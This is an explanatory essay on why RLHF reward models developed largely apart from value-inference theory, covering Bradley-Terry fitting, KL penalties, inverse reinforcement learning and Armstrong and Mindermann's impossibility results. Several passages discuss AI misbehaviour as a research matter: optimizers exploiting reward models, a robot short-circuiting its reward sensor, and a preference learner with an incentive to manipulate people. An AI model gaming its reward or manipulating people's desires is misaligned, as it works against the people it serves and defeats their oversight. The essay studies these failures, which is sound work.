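# Why RLHF Developed Largely Independently of Value-Inference Theory

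## What is the gap between RLHF and value-inference theory?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. OpenAI credited the method when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, and developers of leading language models have used versions of it since.

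Value-inference theory is the study of when and under what assumptions an observer can infer an agent's values from its behaviour. Much of it is mathematical, and its most discussed results are negative, showing that no amount of recorded behaviour is enough by itself to determine what a person values.

RLHF and value-inference theory both use human behaviour as data and produce a function that assigns numbers to outcomes. On the whole, the theory's negative results had little effect on how engineers built reward models, the trained functions that score each output, though one might have expected them to matter a good deal to anyone fitting such a function to human choices.

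### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text. When asked for the capital of France, it may ask for the capital of Germany, because it is extending a pattern of questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats as canonical the three-stage recipe that OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT and later used for ChatGPT.

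The recipe begins with instruction tuning. Engineers train the model on about 10,000 examples of requests with good answers, until it answers requests instead of just continuing them. Next, they collect comparisons by having the model produce two or more answers to the same prompt and paying a person, called a labeler, to mark the better one. OpenAI used comparisons for 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model. In the final stage, the language model answers prompts (31,000 in OpenAI's case), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

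A recorded comparison captures only part of the labeler's judgment. Anthropic's early interface let labelers rate their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favoring one answer to strongly favoring the other, but training used only which answer they preferred. The preferred answer may also be bad, since a labeler who sees two wrong answers picks the less bad one.

The reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and a complete answer. Each prompt and answer make up a whole episode, unlike a game in which one move changes what comes next. The point of having a reward model is that it can score answers without a labeler present. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which set the pattern for later work, argued that reinforcement learning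 can need thousands of hours of experience and that having people rate all of it would be too expensive.

The reward model is only a stand-in for the labelers, however, and an optimizer that pushes hard enough will find answers that score well for reasons no labeler would endorse. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training maximizes

average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

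where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving. Take an answer that the trained model gives eight times as often as the starting model did. It adds log 8, or about 2.1, to the average that makes up the divergence, so with β at 0.1 it costs about 0.2 points of score. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it began.

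By 2026 this kind of training had become one of several components. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and he sees most of the innovation in the last of these. A piece of AI-written feedback costs less than a cent, while a human comparison costs a dollar or more. Even so, AI feedback has not fully replaced human comparisons, which companies often regard as a major technical advantage.

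### The Bradley-Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, engineers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum gives a 73% chance that the labeler prefers A. Equal scores would give 50%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. In the 2017 version, the items were short video clips of an agent's behaviour, and a clip's score was the sum of the rewards at each moment in it.

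Training adjusts the reward model to lower its cross-entropy loss. For a single comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

If the labeler picks A in the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler picks B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Over many comparisons of the same two answers, the average loss is lowest when the predicted percentage matches the observed one. If 73 labelers in 100 pick A, the best fit puts A's score about one point above B's. If 90 pick A, the difference is log(90/10), or about 2.2 points. The gap between two scores therefore measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. For example, a trivial flaw that every labeler notices can produce a larger gap than a serious flaw that half of them miss.

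If we add 5 to both scores, A has 7 and B has 6, but the difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%. No number of comparisons could distinguish the old scores from the new ones. We could even add a different constant for each prompt, because labelers only compare answers to the same prompt. A reward function is called identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. The scores here are not identifiable, but this does no harm, because raising the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount gives the optimizer no reason to favour any of them. Christiano and colleagues noted that the position of the rewards was "underdetermined by our learning problem" and rescaled them to average zero.

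"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" deals with human error almost as briefly. Its model includes a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other. This limits the predicted chance that a person picks the higher-scoring clip to 95%. When that clip leads by one point, the predicted chance is 71%, compared with 73% without the allowance for error.

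### Inferring values from behaviour

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour or from its policy, meaning its rule for acting in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer supplies the reward function and an algorithm looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Ng and Russell (2000) set out early methods for IRL in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but a large set of reward functions still makes the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero for everything always belongs to that set, because under it no action is better than any other. As a rule of thumb, Ng and Russell preferred the reward function that most sharply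 separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives.

IRL usually works from demonstrations, whereas Christiano and colleagues used comparisons. A person who cannot demonstrate how a robot with many joints and a non-human body should move may still recognize good movement on a screen, which is all a comparison requires.

Researchers usually account for people's suboptimal choices by assuming noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often but make random errors. In its standard form, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. Ordinary reward model training therefore already includes a model of human error, and much IRL research relies on the same one.

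Inferring preferences from choices breaks down when people make systematic mistakes, through bias, forgetfulness or short-sighted planning, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Random mistakes average out as data accumulate, but systematic ones do not. Suppose 73 labelers in 100 choose the longer of two equally good answers because they take length as a sign of effort. The formula will score the longer answer one point higher, exactly as it would if people valued length for its own sake.

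How much this matters depends on what one hopes to learn. In *Ambitious vs Narrow Value Learning*, Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, describes two ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, a machine learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if that person died tomorrow. At the narrow end, it learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants a bug fixed without introducing new ones. A narrow learner may correct what the user would recognize as errors, but it does not pursue wildly different goals on the user's behalf.

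*What is ambitious value learning?* (Rohin Shah, 2018) defines the goal as learning a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, that captures what people care about, so that a more capable optimizer can serve those concerns better than people do themselves. A system that imitates people can succeed even if it copies their mistakes, but one that is supposed to surpass them has to separate their mistakes from their values. In the comments on the essay, Shah says this requires a good model of the mistakes humans make.

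Christiano's impression is that most practitioners do not think of the ambitious problem "even as a long-term research goal". That would partly explain why they felt able to ignore theorems about it. He himself thinks it is unclear whether anything less than the ambitious version would solve the problem people ultimately care about, since a clever enough machine will make far better plans than humans do, and fixing recognizable errors is not enough for that. But he also thinks safety researchers have been too quick to dismiss the narrow version. Staying in effective control of one's AI systems, for instance, is a fairly clear goal, and a machine might learn it without first resolving what a person values in the very long run.

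### The claim to be explained

The claim is partly mathematical and partly historical. On the mathematical side, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even complete knowledge of how a person acts is not enough to determine that person's reward function, and argued that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Inferring the reward function also requires normative assumptions about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake, which "cannot be deduced exclusively from observations".

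The historical half is that reward model design did not change in response. The evidence for this is fairly direct. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues fitted rewards with the Bradley-Terry formula and a cross-entropy loss, and in 2026 Lambert gives the same formula and loss as standard. If anything, the treatment of human error has become less detailed, because the standard loss omits the 2017 version's term for the 10% of answers given at random. Lambert also remarks that the RLHF literature rarely mentions IRL, although the two fields share a high-level problem statement. He attributes this mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable way of doing RLHF.

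RLHF's developers knew about value-inference theory. The 2017 paper cites Ng and Russell and describes its method as a possible special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which a robot tries to maximize the reward function of a human it works with. RLHF's success does not count against the theorem, because a reward model can predict labelers' choices accurately whether or not those choices reflect what the labelers value.

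### What would count as influence, and as an explanation

A theory can influence practice by supplying an algorithm that practitioners run more or less as published. IRL would have influenced RLHF this way if laboratories had used one of Ng and Russell's algorithms to train their reward models on demonstrations. A theory can also supply a modelling assumption for a method that came from elsewhere, as the 1952 work on paired comparisons did for the reward model.

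Theory can influence RLHF without appearing in its code. Christiano and colleagues introduce their work with the concern that the objectives of AI systems may not match human values, citing Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell among others. This concern helped determine which problem they worked on. Theory can also help engineers diagnose failures. For example, the assumption of noisy rationality fails when labelers share the same mistakes, which explains why hiring more labelers will not correct a reward model's bias toward long answers.

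The claim that RLHF developed largely independently of value-inference theory concerns methods and modelling assumptions, because a reward model's design consists of these. This is narrower than saying the theory had no influence, since it leaves open how far the theory shaped which problems researchers chose and how they diagnosed failures.

Three tests help sort the many possible explanations for the gap. One is whether the proposed cause was present while the design was taking shape, roughly between the 2017 paper and InstructGPT in 2022. ChatGPT's commercial success came too late to explain the original design, though it may help explain why few people revisited it.

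An explanation should also predict which theories practitioners used and which they did not. Christiano and colleagues took their formula from statistics and connected it to the Luce-Shepard choice rule, a theory of how people choose among options, so the gap cannot be explained by saying that engineers do not read theory. A better explanation would identify something that the borrowed theory had and the impossibility results lacked.

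The explanation must also cover why the gap has persisted. The early experiments in 2017 used clips one or two seconds long and at most a few hours of human time per task. Developers who want the most from human data now spend hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars on it. If a shortage of time or money had kept a richer model of human error out of the first systems, we would expect better-funded systems to include one. A good explanation has to account for its absence or show that it was adopted under another name.

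## What do the impossibility results prove?

The oldest of these results concerns an agent that makes no mistakes. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell suppose that an observer knows how the world responds to every action and sees what a perfectly rational agent does in each situation. They then work out which reward functions fit. A reward function fits if, in every state, the agent's usual action brings at least as much long-run reward as any other action would. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition like this, for a list R with one reward per state:

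(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every action a

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R is the long-run reward the agent collects from each starting state by following its policy π, where γ makes later rewards count for less. P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's usual action and the alternative a. The left side therefore compares where the usual action leads with where a would lead.

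These are linear inequalities, so the rewards that satisfy them fill a region. A constant reward always lies in that region, because it makes the left side zero. Ng and Russell's rule of thumb for choosing one reward also includes a penalty that favours rewards concentrated in a few states. The agent's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the chosen reward to the others in the region.

### Ambiguity that more experiments can remove

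Amin and Singh separate harmless ambiguity about an agent's rewards from the kind that could mislead an observer. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, never changes what is optimal in any environment. For example, an agent whose rewards in four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves exactly like one whose rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 from the first list and dividing by 3 gives the second. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and compare it to counting money in dollars or cents. They deal with it by convention, setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. The constant that one can add to all of a reward model's scores is the same kind of harmless ambiguity.

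No series of experiments can rule out a constant reward, so Amin and Singh require an algorithm to recover the reward only when it is not constant.

The remaining ambiguity comes from watching the agent in too few environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Its routes could mean that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is less rewarding than x and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new routes show that y has some reward. In a further maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y instead, so the observer can infer roughly how the two rewards compare.

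An experimenter with complete control over the environment can recover the entire reward function through a series of experiments. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and keeps the winners until only the best state remains. The same procedure finds the worst state. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent prefers the gamble at one set of odds and the certain state at another, the state's reward lies between the expected rewards of those two gambles. Each further experiment halves this interval for every state. For 100 states and a precision of one hundredth, the procedure takes about 21 experiments, 7 for each of the three stages. In general, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number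 of states and ε the permitted error.

Amin and Singh consider such control unrealistic. They show that when an experimenter can choose only from a limited set of environments, a greedy strategy needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan. This strategy always picks the environment expected to rule out the most rewards. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch later found comparable conditions for agents whose choices are partly random.

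All of this depends on knowing how the agent turns rewards into actions. Suppose a person in the maze keeps taking a detour because she misremembers where a wall is. An observer who assumes she is rational will conclude that she likes something along the detour. Watching her in more mazes may not correct that conclusion, because she may misremember those too.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that the observer knows how rational the agent is. Their world has states, actions and rules for what happens next, but no reward. A person's policy, π, gives the action they take in each state. The person's reward function, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner, p, is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. If p(R) = π, the pair (p, R) is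 a decomposition of the policy.

The observer in this setup already knows the person's policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and so would learn nothing from watching further. The remaining task is to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner p that returns the policy π for every reward function R. Since p(R) is always π, the policy rules out no reward function.

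They relate the theorem to David Hume's argument that no description of what is the case can establish what ought to be, unless one adds a further premise. It also has a form in terms of probability. To judge how likely a policy is given a reward function, an observer has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

The term P(p) is the observer's prior belief about how people turn values into actions. Without it, the left side cannot be calculated, however much behaviour the observer has recorded.

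### How badly a helper could do

Not knowing the reward function would matter little if a machine could find a cautious course of action that was acceptable under every candidate reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out using a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studied a different problem with the same structure.

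Everitt and colleagues consider a robot whose reward signal may be wrong. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. If the robot stays in the shower, its true reward may be very low. If it bakes cakes instead, the cake reading may be the faulty one and the shower reading correct. Without some assumption about which readings can be wrong, the robot has no basis for choosing.

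They measure the damage by regret, the reward the best possible policy would have earned minus the reward the machine earned. They prove that, when any error is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst available policy.

The proof works by reversing the reward. It pairs a world in which each step earns a true reward between 0 and 1 with a world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r. The sensor errors in the second world undo the reversal, so the robot sees the same readings in both worlds and must behave the same way in both. Suppose that over ten steps the best possible total is 10 and the worst is 0. A robot that earns 7 in the first world has a regret of 3, but it earns only 3 in the reversed world and has a regret of 7. A robot that earns 5 in each world has a regret of 5 in each. Since the two regrets always add up to 10, at least one of them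 must be 5 or more.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the person's policy replaces the sensor reading, and the unknown planner replaces the error. A machine that picks a compatible reward function and maximizes it may incur at least half of the largest possible regret.

### Explaining a choice of cake

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three ways to decompose any policy into a planner and a reward function. They call these degenerate because each puts all the information about the person's behaviour into either the planner or the reward function. For example, a person might always pick cake over salad, and a machine might infer the person's reward function and then maximise it as well as it can.

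| Decomposition | Reward for cake and salad | How the planner produces the choice | What the helper does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 and 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Serves cake |
| Anti-greedy | −1 and 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Serves salad and keeps cake away |
| Indifferent | 0 and 0 | Returns "cake" whatever the rewards are | Has no reason to serve either |

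The greedy decomposition gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so by definition the person never errs. The anti-greedy one reverses both the rewards and the planner, which leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. In the indifferent one, the person has no preferences and acts only from habit.

All three decompositions predict that the person will pick cake tomorrow. Watching a thousand more meals, raising the price of cake or adding fruit to the menu would not distinguish them, because whatever the person did would be part of the policy, and we could rebuild all three from the larger policy. Asking the person does not solve the problem by itself, because an answer is one more action in the policy.

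The helper's options also illustrate the regret bound. If it serves cake, it loses nothing under the greedy decomposition and a full point under the anti-greedy one, and if it serves salad, the reverse is true. If it tosses a coin, it loses half a point on average under either decomposition, and no other rule guarantees a smaller average loss.

Most people would prefer a decomposition that is not in the table. Perhaps the person enjoys cake but cares more about their health, and gives in when cake is in front of them. A helper who believed this might stop buying cake or cut smaller slices. This decomposition predicts the same choices as the others, so any reason to find it more plausible must come from something other than the choices.

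### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that an observer cannot rule out the anti-greedy account of the cake by preferring simpler explanations. That preference is why results of this sort rarely trouble scientists in practice. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, for example, and people choose a simple one.

They measure the simplicity of a decomposition by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs more weight, typically halving the weight for each additional bit.

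Applying a decomposition's planner to its reward function produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy. Anyone who has the policy can also build a degenerate decomposition with a few more lines of code, for instance a planner that always returns the policy, paired with a reward of zero. The degenerate decompositions are therefore close to the minimum complexity.

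Suppose, for example, that the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long and that each basic operation adds at most 100 bits. Any decomposition must then take at least 999,900 bits, because a shorter one could be turned into a program for the policy of under a million bits. The indifferent decomposition needs two operations, one to build the planner and one to attach the reward, so it takes at most 1,000,200 bits. That is within 300 bits of the shortest possible decomposition.

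The sensible decomposition is probably much longer than the degenerate ones, as Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, because it has to specify how large each bias is for each person and situation. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias has to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and by how much. The degenerate decompositions need no such detail, because they treat the person as either never biased (the greedy one) or always fully biased (the anti-greedy one).

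They also argue that the policy does not settle these details. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change how people describe their own values. Someone who decomposes a policy therefore adds information about their own culture and history. If that information took 10,000 bits beyond the policy, a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate accounts by a factor of roughly 2 to the power of 10,000. No observation could reduce that factor, because all the accounts predict the same behaviour.

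A further result does not depend on the conjecture. Suppose the sensible decomposition, whatever it is, consists of a planner p and a reward function R, and both are negated. The reversed planner, −p, does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Given −R, it therefore returns p(R), the person's actual policy. The new pair fits the behaviour perfectly and is at most a few symbols longer than the original. But its reward function is the exact opposite, so a machine that adopted it would work against everything the person values.

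A difference of a few symbols can still matter under a simplicity prior, since ten bits change the odds by a factor of about a thousand. But whether the original or its reversal is shorter depends on details such as how compactly the programming language expresses "highest" and "lowest", not on the person's values.

The same ambiguity affects what counts as manipulation. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, manipulative advertisements lead people to buy a product, and the purchase fits two accounts. On the first, the buyers are rational throughout and the purchase shows what they want. On the second, their values never changed, and the advertisements pushed them into a choice that is bad by those values. A machine that assigns even a small probability to the first account may have an incentive to manipulate people, because it can choose which desire to create and will do best by creating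 one that is easy to satisfy.

### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano made an informal version of the argument in 2015, two years before his paper on learning from human comparisons. His "easy goal inference problem" assumes a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited memory and speed. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. This is ambitious value learning without the practical difficulties, and Christiano considered it "wide open".

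Christiano calls the model of human mistakes "the main affair" because a machine meant to surpass people must separate their mistakes from their values. A perfectly accurate model of an expert would only let the machine imitate that expert perfectly. To do better, the machine needs the model of mistakes to tell which parts of the expert's behaviour to discard and which to keep.

A chess program that imitates an average player will reproduce the player's blunders. If we specify that the player wants to win, the program can identify the blunders as mistakes and avoid them. For most decisions, nobody can state the goal so clearly. A mayor who approves a road that later causes congestion may have misjudged the traffic or cared more about the shops along the route.

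Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but this does not help to separate mistakes from preferences, since the three accounts of the cake make equally accurate predictions. Christiano also doubts that researchers could write the error model by hand. Existing error models were very simple, such as noise in the observations or randomness in the choices, whereas human decisions result from many interacting processes shaped by evolution. He suspects that any principled answer to what the brain optimizes would be something like reproductive success, which is not what researchers hoped to learn. He thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

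Christiano makes a practical distinction between narrow and broad domains that is absent from the theorem. He thinks we can infer goals well in sufficiently narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right, and he adds that this had been good enough so far. Driving from one place to another is narrow enough, but designing a city, running a company and setting policy have consequences that spread too widely. He still called the approach of inferring what users want and helping them get it "particularly promising", partly because researchers could build such systems immediately and see how well they worked.

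### How far the theorem reaches

Armstrong and Mindermann's result that any reward function fits any policy is beyond dispute, but they acknowledge that it is unsurprising because it places no restriction on the planner. Their results about simplicity are more surprising but less secure, because they depend on more conditions.

One condition concerns the programming language, because the length of the shortest program for something depends on it. Somebody could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible decomposition of human behaviour and every rival takes pages. The simplest decomposition would then be the right one. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most the size of a translator between them, but there is no upper limit on how large the translator can be. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their propositions to "reasonable" languages,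 in which each basic operation adds no more than a small constant to a program's length, and they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

This is a real gap in the formal result, but it is little help to someone who wants to infer values. Designing the language with the convenient 0 would require already knowing the sensible decomposition, so the choice of language would itself be a normative assumption.

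The size of the constant also matters. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper in 2018, published its referees' reports on a draft. One referee pointed out that if the constant is large, the group of simplest decompositions is enormous, so it means little that the degenerate ones belong to it. The final version states its theorems differently from the draft, but neither version puts a number on the constant.

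The same referee objected that the draft assumed, without justification, that the sensible decomposition contains a lot of information beyond the policy. The authors' reply convinced the referee, who raised the paper's score. In the final version, the corresponding claim is the conjecture about complexity, which the paper supports with qualitative arguments. The conjecture would be hard to prove, because a proof would need a formal definition of a sensible decomposition, and anyone with that definition would already be close to solving the problem.

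There is a good objection to the conjecture. The sensible decomposition may be very complex, but so is the policy, and the difference between them is what matters. If people act by pursuing values with imperfect planning, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain those values and that planning. The degenerate decompositions, which are built from the policy, would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. Physicists could likewise always describe the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens, yet nobody thinks this prevents them from discovering the laws of nature.

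The comparison with physics offers limited reassurance because a helper must act on the division it chooses. A physicist who divided laws from starting conditions in a strange way could still predict every event correctly, but a helper who divides planner from reward wrongly can predict correctly and still serve salad to someone who loves cake. It is also uncertain whether anything in the brain divides neatly into values and planning. Even if the objection succeeds against the conjecture, the reversed decomposition remains about as simple as the sensible one. The conjecture is therefore the weakest part of the argument, and a defender of Occam's razor would most need to answer the reversal.

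Other measures of simplicity do not obviously do better. Counting running time as well as length does not rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy does. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the same is true of the other two degenerate pairs if the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because the greedy planner and the zero reward are already minimally complex. Requiring the planner and reward function to have similar complexity would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could then divide the situations into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each. Banning any particular bad answer takes only a few bits, but similar ones remain.

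The referees also disagreed about how much the paper mattered. One noted that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret result, and advised the authors to put more emphasis on simplicity. Another welcomed the paper as a theoretical motivation for better models of human irrationality. A third complained that it involved no experiments with people and offered few solutions. This referee wrote that researchers normally use IRL to reproduce good performance, and that existing methods come close enough even though they may not recover the true reward. None of these comments disputes the proof, but they suggest why a reader who wanted a working system might accept the theorem and change nothing, since a machine can perform a task well under many of the reward functions that fit.

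### Inference with normative assumptions

The theorem rules out inferring values from behaviour with no assumptions about the planner, or with simplicity as the only assumption. It leaves open inference with stronger assumptions, which every working method makes. Assuming noisy rationality, for example, fixes the planner in advance and so excludes the anti-greedy account of the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption and simplicity too weak, and they see "a large space to explore between these two extremes".

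Engineers who fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula are therefore making a normative assumption, even if they don't call it one. The theorem implies that more data of the same kind cannot show that the assumption is correct.

Everitt and colleagues show how a modest assumption can help. They suppose that designers have made the reward signal trustworthy in certain states, such as when a robot is back in the laboratory, and that only a limited number of other states have faulty signals. With richer data, the robot can then sometimes overcome the errors completely. Similarly, researchers could identify some choices in which people reliably do what they value, perhaps simple and familiar ones, and use these to detect mistakes elsewhere. But behaviour alone, again, cannot establish which choices are reliable.

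People manage this kind of inference every day. We judge that a friend wanted to catch the train but misread the timetable, and others who know the friend usually agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. They propose looking for a minimal set of such assumptions, drawing on people's frequent agreement about who is being irrational. A machine with the right set might then learn the rest from data.

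Their first proposal is to look inside the agent. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and only one unlikely hand can beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call.

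If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to learn her motive, which her action alone does not reveal. One version of the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But we would have to trust that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents it, and a human brain has no labels. Linking the brain's internal states to beliefs and desires also requires assumptions. In practice, people would watch Alice in other games, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that doing so already relies on a great many normative assumptions.

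The same difficulty came up in the discussion of a later post by Armstrong on learning preferences. One commenter suggested combining a way to elicit preferences that needs few built-in assumptions with an equally robust way to aggregate them. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would be enough. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong replied that he was about to publish a post on that question.

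## Did the builders of RLHF know the theory?

Documents from 2017 and 2018 contradict most of the idea that the engineers who built reward models published in different places from value-inference theorists, worked with different people and read different papers. Such a separation would perhaps be the simplest explanation for the gap between RLHF and the theory. Signs of it appear in 2019 and 2020, when OpenAI applied the method to language models, but even then the team included people who knew the theory well.

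### Shared venues and authors

The NeurIPS proceedings of 2017 and 2018 each included work on both RLHF and the theory of value inference. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues published their paper on learning from human comparisons, and Amin, Jiang and Singh published one on identifying a reward function by setting a series of tasks. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann published their theorem, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues published a sequel to the RLHF paper, in which they trained agents to play Atari games from human preferences and demonstrations.

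Shared authorship is stronger evidence than attendance at the same large conference, where many people never read each other's papers. Shane Legg of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, co-wrote both the RLHF paper and Everitt and colleagues' paper on faulty reward signals, from which Armstrong and Mindermann took their bound on how badly a helper could do. A year later, Legg and Everitt both contributed to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda for RLHF.

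Leike and colleagues cite several papers that Armstrong wrote or co-wrote, and they thank people at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where he worked, for discussions. The individuals they name for detailed feedback include Owain Evans and Andreas Stuhlmüller, but not Armstrong. Evans and Stuhlmüller had written a paper with Noah Goodman in 2016 on learning the preferences of ignorant and inconsistent agents. In it, the three tried to make explicit assumptions about how people go wrong, which the theorem shows to be necessary.

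Christiano had also done theoretical work. In 2014 he published a paper with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others that used mathematical logic to study how programs could cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In 2015 he set out his own informal version of the impossibility argument, so he already knew the objection to inferring values from behaviour when he became first author of the RLHF paper two years later.

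### What the early papers did with the theory

Christiano and colleagues cite Ng and Russell's work as a way to extract a reward function when people can demonstrate a task. They note that people cannot demonstrate some tasks but can recognize when they are done well. They do not discuss whether the reward inferred from a demonstration would be the right one.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) briefly mentions cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in its related work, suggesting that its method could be seen as an instance of CIRL in which the person may only state preferences. This classifies the method but does not explain how it was developed. Solving a CIRL game means working out, at the same time, how the person should act to inform the machine and how the machine should interpret those actions. In the 2017 system, the person only compares clips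 and a fixed formula interprets the answers, so the algorithm would be the same if nobody had proposed CIRL.

One footnote comes closer to value-inference theory. The 2017 formula adds up the rewards in a clip without giving less weight to later moments, so it assumes the person is indifferent to when things happen. According to the footnote, inferring the person's own discount function would also be reasonable. If impatience is partly a bias, inferring that function would mean learning part of the planner, the map from a person's values to their behaviour. The paper used the simpler option, and with clips one or two seconds long the choice can hardly have mattered.

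The theorem was not available to cite in 2017. Leike and colleagues, writing later, cite it once, in a section on alternatives to their own approach. Reviewing IRL, they note that well-designed tasks can identify a fully rational person's reward function, and that researchers can relax some assumptions about rationality. In full generality, however, they say the problem "becomes impossible to solve", citing Armstrong and Mindermann. They also object that acting on one's preferences is a slow way to communicate them. Someone who wants coffee every morning at eight can say so in a sentence, but an observer would have to watch them make it for several days to infer this.

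Leike and colleagues therefore use the theorem to argue for reward modeling over learning from behaviour alone. They do not ask whether it also applies to reward modeling, even though the same passage describes IRL as one approach to reward modeling that uses behaviour as the feedback. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, a person's policy also includes asking for coffee and choosing between two clips. Asking people for feedback may make their intentions much easier to infer, but a machine still needs an assumption about how the feedback relates to those intentions.

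Leike and colleagues openly assume that a machine can learn users' intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". They argue that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning has succeeded with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled examples. Armstrong and Mindermann also started from people's ability to learn what others want, and concluded that people must share normative assumptions, which a machine would need too. The two positions are compatible, but Leike and colleagues assume the result they need without specifying how people's feedback differs from their intentions.

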